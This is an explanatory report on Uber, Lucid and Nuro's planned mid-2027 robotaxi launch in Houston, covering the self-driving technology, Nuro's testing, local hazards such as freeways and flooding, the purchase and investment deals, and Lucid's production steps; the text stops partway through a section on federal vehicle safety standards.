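# Uber's planned 2027 robotaxi launch in Houston with Lucid and Nuro

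## What Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced for Houston

On June 17, 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber, the California electric carmaker Lucid, and the self-driving technology developer Nuro announced that they would bring robotaxis to Houston, Texas, in the middle of 2027. Robotaxis are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. In their joint release, the companies named Houston as the second market for the service, after the San Francisco Bay Area. Riders will be able to book the cars only through Uber, and the companies plan to expand to "dozens" more markets over the coming years.

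Lucid, Nuro, and Uber had founded the program eleven months earlier, in July 2025, aiming to launch first in a major US city in 2026. They chose the Bay Area, and have since moved the launch there to the first quarter of 2027. As of November 24, 2026, Houston was still the next US market, with a launch planned for 2027 (Maxwell, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, 2026). If both dates hold, the launches will be perhaps three to six months apart, leaving the companies little time to apply in Texas what they learn from paying riders in California.

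### What it takes for a car to drive itself

The robotaxi uses the Nuro Driver, Nuro's automated driving system (the hardware and software that together do the driving). It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Lucid (2026), the car the partners showed in January has some sensors in its body and others in a low roof module called the "halo", and an Nvidia computer processes their data.

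SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, which Nuro is building, the system does all the driving and needs no human to take over, but only under the conditions its makers set for where and when it drives. Level 5 would remove those conditions, and nobody sells it. The conditions on Level 4 matter a great deal for a taxi service, but short press definitions tend to omit them. Bloomberg's *Lucid, Nvidia Team Up on Driverless Technology for Consumers* (2025), for example, describes a Level 4 car as handling "all driving tasks".

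Engineers call the limit the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and hours for which they design the driving system. California's permit for Nuro's driverless tests sets limits of the same kind. It covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at speeds up to 45 miles an hour, day or night, Electrek reported. Those are legal limits on a test, and Nuro's engineers may design for more than the permit allows. A cap of 45 miles an hour would keep a car off most freeways at normal speed. Houston is spread out and depends on its freeways, so a service under the same cap could handle short local trips but would be a poor way to cross town.

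A Level 4 car also has to handle failures and conditions outside its domain by itself, because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. It must bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling onto the shoulder. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) points out that passengers can't ask a driver what is going on, so the car's screen has to explain the pause. Lucid has released an image of that screen showing a planned right turn across a crosswalk and a message that the car is waiting for pedestrians.

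During tests, a trained safety operator sits in the driver's seat and can take control if the system makes a mistake. The job is mostly watching, and people are not very good at watching a machine that nearly always gets it right. In 2018, one of Uber's own test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety operator had been watching a television show on her phone, Maxwell writes. Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 of the Lucid cars have tested on public roads in the San Francisco area and Houston, and that all of them had a human in the driver's seat until November 2026. The driverless tests that began that month are in the Bay Area, while GeekRadar still describes safety operators behind the wheel in Houston.

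After the operator leaves the car, staff elsewhere will still provide remote assistance, which means guiding the car or helping its riders when it is stuck. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, for example, an assistant could look at the camera images and confirm a way around, while the system in the car still steers and brakes. Passengers can use controls in the cabin to contact support or ask the car to pull over, and Uber is designing these passenger features. Guiding a stuck car in city traffic may well be harder than supporting its passengers, but the June release did not specify which company will do it.

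### Who does what

Lucid builds the vehicle, a version of its Gravity electric SUV, and installs the sensors and computers on its own assembly line. The car receives Nuro's software later, when Uber commissions it. The division between Lucid's work and Nuro's is quite exact, and GeekRadar, drawing on an engineering account by Lucid, explains it with braking. The driving system requests a certain rate of deceleration and does not have to specify the pressure on a brake line. Lucid's controls divide the braking between the electric drivetrain, which recovers energy as it slows the car, and the hydraulic brakes, while sensors report how much braking force is available. This lets Nuro write software that does not depend on the details of one car's brakes. It also means that a safe stop depends on both companies, because Lucid's hardware has to carry out what Nuro's software correctly requests.

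Nuro supplies the driving system and also leads its validation. Under the July 2025 plan, it took charge of the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the robotaxi will operate safely. The case covers dozens of categories and relies on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads. It is normal in the industry for a company to validate its own system, but it means outsiders learn more from what Nuro is willing to do in public, such as taking the operator out of the car, than from its statements that validation is going well.

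Uber designs the rest of the cabin experience, including the seat heating, climate and music controls on the passengers' screens, and it brings the riders. TTNews' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo* quotes Nuro's post from the day of the announcement: "Built by @LucidMotors. Driven by @nuro." The largest change for Uber is probably who owns the cars. In its ordinary business, drivers bring their own vehicles, and an idle car costs Uber very little. Under this plan, Uber and its fleet partners, companies that own or run robotaxis on its behalf, will own and operate the vehicles. They will have to charge, clean and repair them whether or not anyone wants a ride, and the plan calls for at least 35,000 vehicles worldwide.

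Uber previously tried to develop its own self-driving cars. In December 2016, then chief executive Travis Kalanick put autonomous cars on San Francisco's streets without the permits California required, and the state ordered them off the road about a week later. The death in Arizona came later, as did a trade-secrets lawsuit from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By 2020, Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, was spending roughly $500 million a year without being close to a product, and investors were privately urging Uber to reconsider, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020).

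Uber sold the unit that December to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks and cars. Aurora (2020) announced that Uber would also invest $400 million in it. In return, Uber got a 26% stake and a guarantee that Aurora's self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network. The deal with Lucid and Nuro looks much the same, with Uber investing in the developers and offering their cars through its app.

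Working through partners saves Uber the cost of research and lets it back several developers at once. Insurance Journal's *Uber to Offer Robotaxis in Houston With Lucid and Nuro* (2026) reports more than a dozen such deals in recent years. Uber announced another, with the carmaker Stellantis and the British developer Wayve, on the same day as the Houston program, as Gil noted in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (2026). The Lucid and Nuro robotaxis may serve only Uber's customers, but Uber is free to offer other companies' cars and already does so in other cities. Relying on partners also gives Uber less control. If Nuro finds a fault in its software or Lucid's factory falls behind, Uber can press its partners and wait, but it no longer has its own engineers to take over the work.

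### Why Houston

The companies said in a press release that they chose Houston because it is the fourth-largest city in the United States, offers a variety of trips, and has a clear regulatory framework, and because Nuro has been there since 2019.

Houston's size and variety make it an attractive market, but not a quick one to enter. Andrew Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, called the large and complex metropolitan area an ideal place to show that the company's technology can "generalize across different geographies and operating environments". That is a fair reason to choose Houston, but he also concedes, perhaps unintentionally, that Nuro still has to show this. Good driving in Palo Alto and Mountain View is encouraging, but it cannot replace tests on Houston's own roads.

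Nuro's local history is a more practical advantage. The company has run Level 4 operations on Houston's public roads, and it claims close relationships with local communities, policymakers and first responders, who need to know how to deal with a driverless car. But it cannot have built that driverless record with the Gravity, because every Gravity on public roads carried a safety operator until the Bay Area tests of November 2026. Nuro still has to prove this car in Houston. A clear legal framework is also valuable to anyone planning a launch because it sets out what a company must do to get permission, but the company must still meet those requirements.

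### What the companies left open

An Uber spokesperson declined to say how many cars Houston will get and promised more details closer to launch, Insurance Journal reported. Uber also put off naming its Houston fleet partner. The June release did not give fares, operating hours or a service area, the mapped zone within which a robotaxi service accepts trips. The next large announcement, on November 24, did not provide these details either. Kothari and Maxwell listed the four Bay Area cities where driverless tests had begun, but neither they nor GeekRadar gave a fleet size, service area, fare or timetable for Houston.

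Some of these omissions matter more than others. Companies seldom publish fares more than half a year ahead, and Uber can set them quickly. The lack of a named fleet partner seems more important, because whoever runs the cars day to day will need time to hire and train people. Fleet size matters most for what the launch will mean to Houston residents, since either ten cars in one neighborhood or several hundred across the city would fit the announcement.

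The word "launch" is loose in another way too. The companies promised a "robotaxi service" with Level 4 technology, but they did not write in the release that the first public rides would take place without a safety operator. News reports called the service "driverless", which is surely what the companies intend. But they could still announce a launch if the service opened with operators in the front seats, or only to invited riders. A stricter test is whether a member of the public has paid for a ride in a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

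The date is also somewhat flexible. Gil wrote that the service should arrive "by mid-2027", which sounds like a deadline, but the companies wrote "in mid-2027" and named no month. An August opening would arguably still count as mid-2027, but an October one would not.

The companies called even this an expectation. At the end of the release, they warned that the pace of technical development, testing and validation, operational outcomes and regulatory developments could all change the result, and said they had no duty to update their statements unless the law required it. Listed companies attach similar language to nearly every forecast, so it is not a sign of private doubt. But it does mean that a lack of news in spring 2027 would not confirm that the date stands.

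The companies have much to do before the first paid ride. Nuro has to test in Houston until it can run the cars there without a safety operator. Lucid has to build production validation vehicles, which are cars from the factory line used to prove that it can make and certify the finished design. It will use them for homologation, the process of showing that a vehicle meets the legal standards for sale and road use, and then build the cars for public service. The service needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run commercially without human drivers. Uber needs a working depot, where it expects construction to begin only in early 2027, and a partner to run the fleet from it. Once the service opens, Uber will have to compete for riders with Waymo, which already operates in Houston.

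## Testing the cars until the safety operator can leave

Nuro's engineers test the car in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads under supervision before removing the safety operator. Nuro has taken the operators out of its Lucid cars in the Bay Area, but it has not announced the same step in Houston. An empty driver's seat on Houston's streets is probably the most useful sign of progress toward the launch.

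### How Nuro tests

In simulation, engineers run the driving software inside a computer model of a street. They can take a scene from a real drive, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and repeat it a thousand times with the pedestrian walking faster, starting later, or crossing in the dark. Nobody gets hurt when the software fails, and the engineers can run the same scenes again after every change to the code. The weakness is that they have to estimate how other road users would react when the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, such as how the driver behind would respond if it braked earlier. They also cannot simulate a hazard that no car has recorded and nobody has imagined.

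Nuro tests real cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, which it opened in 2021 and uses to check new behaviors before trying them in public traffic (Nuro, 2025). Staff can rearrange the intersections and traffic lights to recreate problems the cars have encountered elsewhere. They also stage events too rare or dangerous to wait for on the street, including pedestrians who emerge from hidden spots at night, erratic cyclists and traffic signals that have lost power. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro also ran driverless tests there, with staged pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations, before it removed the operators in the Bay Area.

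Those runs can show that the car copes with a known danger when no human is there to help. But they cover only dangers the engineers chose, and the engineers can stage each one only a limited number of times. Las Vegas is also in a desert, so the cars will rarely encounter rain like Houston's there.

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to some situations the engineers did not think of. The car drives in ordinary traffic, among double-parked vans and drivers who wave each other through, and the safety operator takes over if something goes wrong. This protects the public but makes the test a little less informative, because nobody knows for certain whether the car would have hit anything if the operator hadn't intervened. Engineers can recreate the moment in simulation and let the software keep driving, but they again have to estimate what everyone else would have done.

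Driverless testing removes that doubt. If the car can't handle a junction, it has to stop safely and then get going again, perhaps with advice from remote staff, so Nuro is testing its staff and procedures as much as its software. Humans may still be involved when the seat is empty, because Nuro describes on its safety page a teleoperations system that lets people take control of a vehicle if necessary. A bystander cannot tell how often a car needs help, and a service that needs it every few miles would be expensive to run at scale.

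Nuro's safety case has to combine all these results. An engineer might begin with the claim that the car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at night. For that to be true, the sensors must detect the person early enough, the software must predict that they will keep walking, and the brakes must slow the car as hard as the software requests. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence from simulation, the track, the road or Lucid's brake tests. Setting out the argument this way makes it easier for a reviewer to find gaps, such as a claim about sensors in heavy rain that rests only on evidence from dry places.

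Nuro starts with goals from its safety, legal, policy and commercial teams and turns them into requirements that engineers can measure. It tests separate parts of the software, such as routing, and then the whole system in the specific operational design domain where it plans to deploy, before a final validation on public roads. Because Nuro tests for each specific domain, there is good reason not to treat Houston as a formality. Nuro's page on this method does not state what scores a car has to reach, so outsiders cannot check how close the cars are.

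Other developers have relied to different degrees on the same kinds of evidence. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a car with no human controls, so it could not put a safety operator at the wheel. Zoox vice president Qi Hommes says in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that the company relied on analysis and simulation "rather than just driving a lot of miles". Zoox combined those results with track and road data to estimate the overall risk from the software, the vehicle and the people who support it. Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it went driverless. Nuro can follow Waymo's approach because the Gravity has a steering wheel, but it has tested this car autonomously on roads for only about a year. It probably has to rely more on simulation and on what it learned from earlier vehicles.

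### What has to work with nobody at the wheel

The car carries cameras, lidar and radar because they fail in different conditions. Cameras can capture the text on signs and the color of a traffic light, but they work less well in glare and darkness. Lidar is precise even at night, though heavy rain scatters its light. Radar gives a coarser picture but works well in rain and directly measures how fast something is approaching. The software has to combine data from all three and determine which to rely on when their readings conflict.

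The lidar is solid-state, with no large spinning parts, and the computer is Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. The computer runs what Just Auto, a trade publication, calls Nuro's "end-to-end AI foundation model". In an end-to-end design, engineers train a large network to get from sensor data to a driving decision, instead of writing separate rules for each step. Such a system can learn habits of natural driving that are hard to put into rules, but it is harder to inspect. One reason to rerun old tests after each update is that training that improves the system's behavior around cyclists could make it slightly worse at something else.

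Some less glamorous equipment may matter just as much in Houston. NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll* lists microphones to detect sirens and systems to clean the sensors among the features planned for this generation of the Nuro Driver. Without a human driver to see mud on the windshield and turn on the wipers, the car has to detect that its view has become worse, clean the sensor and stop if that doesn't work.

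Once the safety operator leaves, no one is at the brake pedal to take over if a part fails, so Lucid's controls must still deliver the deceleration that Nuro's software requests. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes duplicate pressure and position sensors and a "fail-operational" braking path, meaning that the car can still stop properly after a component fails. The steering also has duplicate sensors. Lucid tests this equipment partly by connecting real control hardware to a simulated car. It also puts the vehicle through cycles of extreme temperature, which seems sensible given Houston's summer heat.

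These descriptions come from the manufacturer, Lucid, which gives no failure rates. But other developers take a similar approach. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, fitted its vehicles with backup power, computing, steering and braking before it ran them driverless on a closed course. It also built an onboard system to monitor faults, which a human in the cab would otherwise help do.

### The Bay Area tests

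Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in late October people were still driving them manually, and that Uber expected the fleet to grow to more than a hundred cars in the coming months. Supervised autonomous driving on Bay Area roads began in December, according to Faisal and the news site Parameter, but Kothari says the road tests began in January. The writers may have counted different drives.

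Uber employees started taking rides in early April 2026, ordering the cars through the ordinary Uber app and riding with a safety operator in the front seat, according to Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* (2026). Passengers give Nuro and Uber information that an engineer's test drives cannot, because they stand on the wrong side of the street, leave a door open, and complain when the car brakes for no obvious reason. Employees are forgiving passengers, though, and they could ask the operator when they were confused.

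California approved two further kinds of test in May. Nuro announced on May 8 that the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, would let it test with passengers and a safety driver, according to Smart Cities Dive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also issued a permit for driverless tests in two counties at up to 45 miles an hour. Only six companies hold that kind of permit in the state, Faisal writes. Nuro then took about six months to use it, so holding a permit is little evidence that a company's car is ready.

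The driverless tests that the partners announced on November 24 take place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. All four are in Santa Clara County, so the partners have started in only one of the two counties open to them. According to Kothari, the program includes more than 100 cars, with hardware and software upgrades over those in the earlier phase. The upgrades may have fixed known problems, but they also mean that part of the year of supervised driving was done with an older version of the car, so Nuro has to show that those results still apply.

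No outside passenger had ridden in the driverless cars when the tests began. Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, expected the first driverless passenger rides "in the coming months", with employees going before the public. GeekRadar notes that in January 2026 the partners aimed to carry customers before the end of the year, and they still gave that date for the Bay Area in their June release about Houston. None of the November reports gave a reason for the move to early 2027. A delay of up to three months is small for this industry, but it came less than six months after the companies repeated the old date.

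Nuro may also still lack two permits it needs before Uber can sell driverless rides in the Bay Area: a deployment permit from the DMV and a driverless ride-hailing permit from the utilities commission. As of May, it had applied for neither, Electrek reported. The November coverage by Kothari, Maxwell, Faisal and GeekRadar did not mention either permit. If Nuro does not have them yet, it has until the end of March to get both, while also giving employees their first driverless rides.

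### The Houston tests

Houston has had the same cars for almost as long. Faisal writes that Nuro has tested around the clock in both regions since December 2025, while Kothari again gives January 2026. Either way, Nuro had been driving in Houston for about five months when the partners announced the service there, and by early 2027 it will have tested there under supervision for more than a year. In the June release, the companies counted nearly 100 engineering vehicles running 24/7 across California and Texas. They did not give a figure for each state, so Houston could have half the fleet or only a handful of cars.

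The companies have also been vague about the test area. Uber wrote in a post reproduced by Transport Topics that the fleet was testing "every day across the city". That suggests more than one neighborhood, but greater Houston covers thousands of square miles, and the companies have not mapped the tests or said whether the cars use the freeways. Round-the-clock driving is valuable because it includes rush hour, the emptier and faster roads of the early morning, and the time when bars close. But a year of it on the same few streets would be much weaker evidence than a year spread across the entire future service area.

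Nuro already had experience in Houston from making deliveries. It started delivering groceries there for the supermarket chain Kroger in 2019, at first in converted Toyota Priuses with safety operators. In 2021 it began delivering pizza for Domino's in the R2, a small electric vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Customers met the R2 at the curb and typed in a code to open the compartment. Through these deliveries, Nuro learned the city's streets and how to run vehicles with nobody inside, which few companies have done.

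However, the deliveries are limited evidence that Nuro can carry passengers, mainly because the R2 drove much more slowly than a car on the freeway. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Under steady braking at 5 meters per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, a car needs about 41 feet to stop from 25 miles an hour, about 133 feet from 45 and about 277 feet from 65. So a system on the freeway has to recognize a stopped car or a fallen ladder several times farther away than the R2 ever had to, and a crash at that speed does far more harm.

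Delivering pizza is also easier than carrying people. Hard braking matters less, and if the vehicle waits ten minutes for help, the worst result is cold food. A robotaxi has to find a legal place to stop near a rider's door, check that nobody is halfway out of the car before it moves, and cope when someone feels sick. The software has also changed a great deal since those deliveries.

### Freeways, heavy rain and flooded streets

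A ride from downtown Houston to either of the city's main airports takes much longer on surface streets than on the freeway. Feeder roads run alongside most of the freeways, and drivers use them to get on and off the freeway and to reach shops. Cars leaving the freeway at high speed cross paths with others slowing to turn into parking lots. The driving system has to estimate the speed of traffic approaching from behind and find a gap within a short stretch of road.

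Nuro cannot learn much about driverless freeway driving from its driverless tests in California, because the permit limits the cars to 45 miles an hour. Supervised cars can practice on freeways in California or Texas, and Nuro may well be doing so, but the absence of an operator matters most on a freeway. If a sensor fails on a quiet street in Los Altos, the car can pull over almost anywhere, while on a Houston freeway it may have to cross several lanes to reach a shoulder. On some stretches the shoulder is narrow or missing. Uber could avoid the problem by opening on surface streets only and adding freeways later, which would probably make the launch date easier to meet.

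Rain is harder to avoid. Houston gets roughly 50 inches a year, more than three times as much as the part of Silicon Valley where Nuro is testing without operators, and much of it falls in short, violent storms. Water on a lens blurs the camera image, spray from trucks interferes with the lidar, and the tires lose grip. The system then has less warning of a hazard when the car needs more distance to stop. Nuro can make the car slow down, as careful human drivers do.

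Flooding is a different problem because the water is easy to see but its depth is hard to measure. Houston's engineers design many streets to hold water temporarily during heavy storms to keep it out of houses, and underpasses can fill quickly. From the driver's seat, three inches of water looks much like three feet. Cameras show only the surface, and lidar may get a return from the surface or none at all. A local driver can remember which underpasses flood or watch what happens to the car in front. Nuro could give its cars similar information by combining detailed maps of road height with warnings from the city and other vehicles in the fleet, but the partners have not said how they will handle flooding.

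The simplest answer is to leave such weather out of the operational design domain and stop taking bookings when the forecast is bad. Cars already on the road when a storm arrives would still need a dry place to stop, ideally before the streets around them flood. A mid-2027 launch would also put the first paying riders in the cars near the start of the Atlantic hurricane season, which begins on June 1.

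### What crash and disengagement counts can show

People assessing a driving system's safety usually ask first about crashes and disengagements, which are moments in testing when the system hands control to the safety operator or the operator takes it. In the June release, the partners did not say how many of either Nuro's Lucid cars had had, or how many miles they had driven. Kothari, Faisal and GeekRadar did not report these numbers in November either. Without the mileage, even a complete list of crashes would not yield a rate, so these accounts give no grounds for calling the car's record good or bad.

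Nuro advertises a total of autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. This is some evidence of safety, since a company that had caused repeated crashes could not make the claim. But the total appears to cover all of Nuro's driving, not just the Gravity's, and miles in a slow delivery vehicle are not equivalent to miles in a large SUV. Safety operators, when on board, may also have prevented incidents. And "at-fault" excludes collisions that other drivers caused, some of which a good human driver would have avoided.

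Disengagements are even harder to interpret. A company that tells its operators to take over at the slightest doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though its tests may be safer. The count also goes up when a company moves to harder roads. If Nuro sent its Houston cars onto the freeways this winter and disengagements doubled, the increase could be a sign of progress. Trends on the same routes under the same instructions are much more informative, but mostly only Nuro can see them.

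Even with no deaths, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. American drivers have in recent years had roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which at the human rate means n is about 250 million.

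A hundred cars averaging 20 miles an hour around the clock would cover about 17.5 million miles in a year. They would need about 14 years to drive 250 million miles, and in practice they would need longer because they have to stop to charge. Neither Nuro nor any other developer with a fleet this size could prove before mid-2027, by mileage alone, that its car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone. Minor crashes are much more common, so they can reveal a bad system sooner. For rare, severe crashes, Nuro has to rely on simulation and closed-course testing, and the public has to trust its judgment of the results.

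### When driverless tests would have to begin in Houston

The Bay Area plan gives a rough idea of how long the safety operators can stay in the Houston cars before the mid-2027 date becomes doubtful. The partners announced driverless tests in the Bay Area on November 24, 2026, and expect to open to the public there between January 1 and March 31, 2027, which is 38 to 127 days later. If Houston needs the same interval and "mid-2027" means June 30, driverless tests in Houston would have to start between February 23 and May 23.

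This calculation relies on a plan that could fail, and nobody has yet bought a driverless ride in one of these cars. If the Bay Area opening slipped to the end of June, the actual interval would be about seven months, and Houston testing would have needed to start in late November 2026 for the service to open by June 30. The calculation also assumes that testing began on the day of the announcement, though Nuro may have started earlier. If the companies count the end of August as mid-2027, the estimated window moves two months later, to between late April and late July.

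Houston may not need the same interval. By spring, Nuro should have several months of driverless experience in the Bay Area, remote staff will have had practice, and every car can benefit from a software fix made there, all of which favors a shorter period. Houston's freeways and storms, and a state authorization process that differs from California's, could require a longer one. Electrek also points out that Waymo spent years testing before it offered paid rides, so even four months would be short by comparison. A start in late February would be reassuring. A start in late May would make it reasonable to doubt the June date, because it would leave only about five weeks to test without operators, give employees driverless rides and fix the problems they reported.

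An early start would also stretch the companies. Late February falls before the end of the Bay Area's launch window, so Nuro might have to begin driverless tests in Houston while still preparing for its first paying customers in California. The original plan left more time between the two. If Nuro has to choose where to send its most experienced people, it will presumably choose the Bay Area.

The partners do not seem to have changed the Houston date, but coverage of their November announcement is less precise than the June release, which said "mid-2027". Maxwell expects Houston to follow "in 2027", and Faisal writes "later in 2027". Neither reported a new delay. Journalists often shorten dates, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a slip. The evidence would be stronger if Uber itself started to write only "2027" and safety operators were still in the cars the following June.

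## Building and paying for the vehicles

Before Uber can carry the public in Houston, Lucid has to build and certify the finished version of the car at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. Uber has been testing with engineering vehicles. Lucid cut output at the factory sharply in 2026 and relies on loans from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Its finances probably matter more to how large the Houston fleet can become than to the launch itself, which may need only a few days of the factory's output.

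### What Uber has agreed to buy

On July 16, 2025, Uber and Lucid signed a vehicle production agreement. Lucid (2025) set out the main terms in a Form 8-K, a report that US public companies file to tell investors about important events. Uber and the fleet operators it designates agreed to buy at least 20,000 Gravity SUVs with automated-driving hardware over the six years after production starts. Lucid was aiming to start production in late 2026.

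The companies signed a second agreement on April 14, 2026, for at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's planned midsize car. Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists that minimum and a new combined total of 35,000, which leaves 10,000 Gravitys. The first contract set a minimum of 20,000 Gravitys, but its offset provision apparently lets part of the midsize order count toward that number. The April deal therefore added 15,000 cars overall but seems to have halved the minimum for the Gravity, the only model that can be ready for Houston in 2027. Lucid does not expect to start building the midsize robotaxi until late 2028.

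Uber has good reason to want a smaller car than the Gravity, a three-row luxury SUV that is expensive to use for a single passenger. Lucid told investors in March 2026 that the two companies were finalizing a midsize deal on a similar scale to the Gravity program, according to an announcement carried by the news agency AAP. AZ Big Media's *Lucid significantly expands its partnership with Uber* quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying the midsize platform would create a clearer path to "stronger unit economics", meaning the revenue and costs of a single car.

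Uber has accepted a minimum, so the order is firmer than a letter of intent. But most of the order is for midsize cars, and that part depends on Lucid continuing to make the ordinary midsize car, meeting volume requirements and quality thresholds, and filling Uber's orders on time. Lucid also needs the relevant permits for cars sold outside the United States. If Lucid fell short on any of these conditions, Uber could presumably argue that it no longer had to buy the full 25,000. The six-year period for these cars would run to about late 2034, which is a long time for a young carmaker to keep meeting every condition.

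Lucid's April summary of the contract doesn't include the price per car, any penalty if Uber buys too few, or how the cars will be divided among cities. It also leaves unclear whether the Gravity minimum would go back up if the midsize order fell through. The commitment covers both Uber and its designated fleet operators, so the partner that Uber hasn't yet named may buy the Houston cars.

### What Uber has paid and what it has promised

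Uber's investments in its two partners come to about $1 billion. Half of that went to Lucid, in two purchases of common stock. Uber agreed to the first, for $300 million, in July 2025, and Lucid (2025) announced on September 4 that the purchase had closed. The second, for $200 million, accompanied the new vehicle order in April 2026. Lucid expected it to close around April 15, subject to customary conditions, and listed no vehicle milestones that it had to reach first. In its first-quarter results, published on May 5 in its *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), Lucid put Uber's total investment at $500 million, so it is reasonable to treat both purchases as paid.

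The money bought shares and was not a deposit on cars, so Uber and its fleet partners still have to pay for each vehicle. Lucid has not disclosed the price, but at an assumed $80,000 each, 10,000 Gravitys would cost $800 million, more than Uber has invested in Lucid so far.

Uber's Lucid shares have done badly as an investment. Uber received 13,715,121 shares under the 2025 agreement, according to Lucid (2026), at nearly $22 each. It paid about $8.32 each for the 24,038,462 it bought in April. The stock traded at $3.46 on November 4, 2026. If Uber still held all its shares, they were worth about $131 million that day, roughly a quarter of what it had paid. With some exceptions, it cannot sell the April shares for 18 months without Lucid's consent. Uber presumably bought the stock mainly to secure a supply of robotaxis, so the loss doesn't mean it regrets the deal, but it may make Uber slower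 to rescue Lucid with a third purchase.

It is much harder to tell how much Nuro has received. In early June 2026, *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro* (Vimal, 2026) put Uber's support at close to $500 million, in a mix of direct investments and funding linked to milestones. The headline says Uber "commits" the money, while the summary says Uber has "channelled" it into Nuro. These differ if Nuro has yet to reach some of the milestones. Nuro is private and does not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot easily check how much Uber has paid. The safest reading is that Uber has paid part of the $500 million and will owe the rest only if Nuro meets its targets.

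Neither company appears to have published those targets. They could plausibly include driverless tests, a public launch or a certain number of cars in service. Milestone payments protect Uber from paying for software that never works, but a delay could cost Nuro money just when it needs more time to fix a problem. The payments also give Nuro a financial reason to decide that a car is ready, though its managers may well resist that pressure.

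Uber can afford these sums, which are part of a larger plan. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a summary of Uber's August 2026 earnings call, puts Uber's commitments to autonomous vehicles at $10 billion over several years. Some of the money buys stakes in software developers, which let Uber see their plans and give it priority in bringing their technology to market. The rest covers fleet operations, real estate and vehicle orders, including a multi-year purchase of 120,000 vehicles on take-or-pay terms, under which a buyer owes money for an agreed quantity even if it takes fewer. If the 120,000 includes Lucid's 35,000, Lucid is supplying a little under a third of the vehicles.

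According to Longport, Uber is also looking for outside investors to fund vehicles so that it doesn't have to keep all of them on its own balance sheet. That could help Houston get cars sooner, but Uber would also need those investors to agree. They will want to know how many paid trips a robotaxi can make a day, and nobody will have good evidence on that until the Bay Area service has run for a while.

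### From the Arizona factory to a working robotaxi

EVMagz describes an early prototype that Lucid assembled in Casa Grande and sent to its headquarters in Newark, California, where Nuro's engineers installed the sensors and other hardware. The car then went to Nuro's site in Santa Clara for its software and first tests. This process suits a few prototypes because engineers can move a camera or reroute a cable as they learn. It would be slow and costly for thousands of cars, and each car would differ slightly from the others.

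Lucid finished delivering its "alpha" test vehicles in the first quarter of 2026. By June, the partners had nearly 100 engineering vehicles on the road, and Lucid's next step was to build production validation vehicles. Lucid announced in its *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026) of August 4 that it had begun delivering these to Nuro, but did not say how many.

Production validation is meant to find faults that careful hand assembly can hide. For example, if a bracket holds a forward camera one degree off its intended angle, an object 300 feet away would appear about 5 feet to one side of its true position, almost half the width of a traffic lane. Technicians can measure a fixed error and correct for it in software. But if the bracket shifts whenever the car hits a pothole, the correction soon becomes wrong, and Lucid has to change the part or the way workers attach it. Engineers also check that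 cables don't rub, that water stays out of the roof module, and that quality stays consistent from car to car.

Lucid can use the same vehicles for homologation, since tests on a car from the real production line are better evidence about the cars it will sell. The factory then begins series production, building the approved design repeatedly for customers. After Nuro's software is installed on a finished car, someone must check that every sensor works and is properly aligned before the car carries a passenger.

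As of early December 2026, Lucid has started production validation of the Gravity robotaxi but does not appear to have announced series production. It has less than a month left to meet its original target of late 2026. The hardware upgrades Kothari described in November could mean that production validation cars have joined the driverless tests, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

Starting series production in January or February would be a small delay and need not affect Houston. The Bay Area schedule is tighter, because Uber plans to open there by the end of March. If Lucid has not begun series production by late February, Uber will have to wait or, if it can, open with a handful of validation cars. Lucid will probably report its fourth-quarter results around then, and the number of robotaxis it has built for paying service would be much more useful than another promise that the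 program is "on track," or anything else it could announce.

Ordinary parts can cause delays too. In February 2026, a problem at a seat supplier significantly reduced deliveries of the Gravity, though Lucid resolved it within the quarter. A robotaxi needs the same seats plus lidar units, extra computers and backup equipment, and the factory can't finish a car without all of them.

### What federal law requires of the car

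Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. Some standards are meant to prevent crashes and cover brakes, lights, mirrors, tire-pressure warnings and electronic stability control. Others are meant to protect people during a crash and cover seat belts, airbags, side-impact protection and roof strength. Electric cars must also limit the risk of electric shock and battery leaks after a crash.

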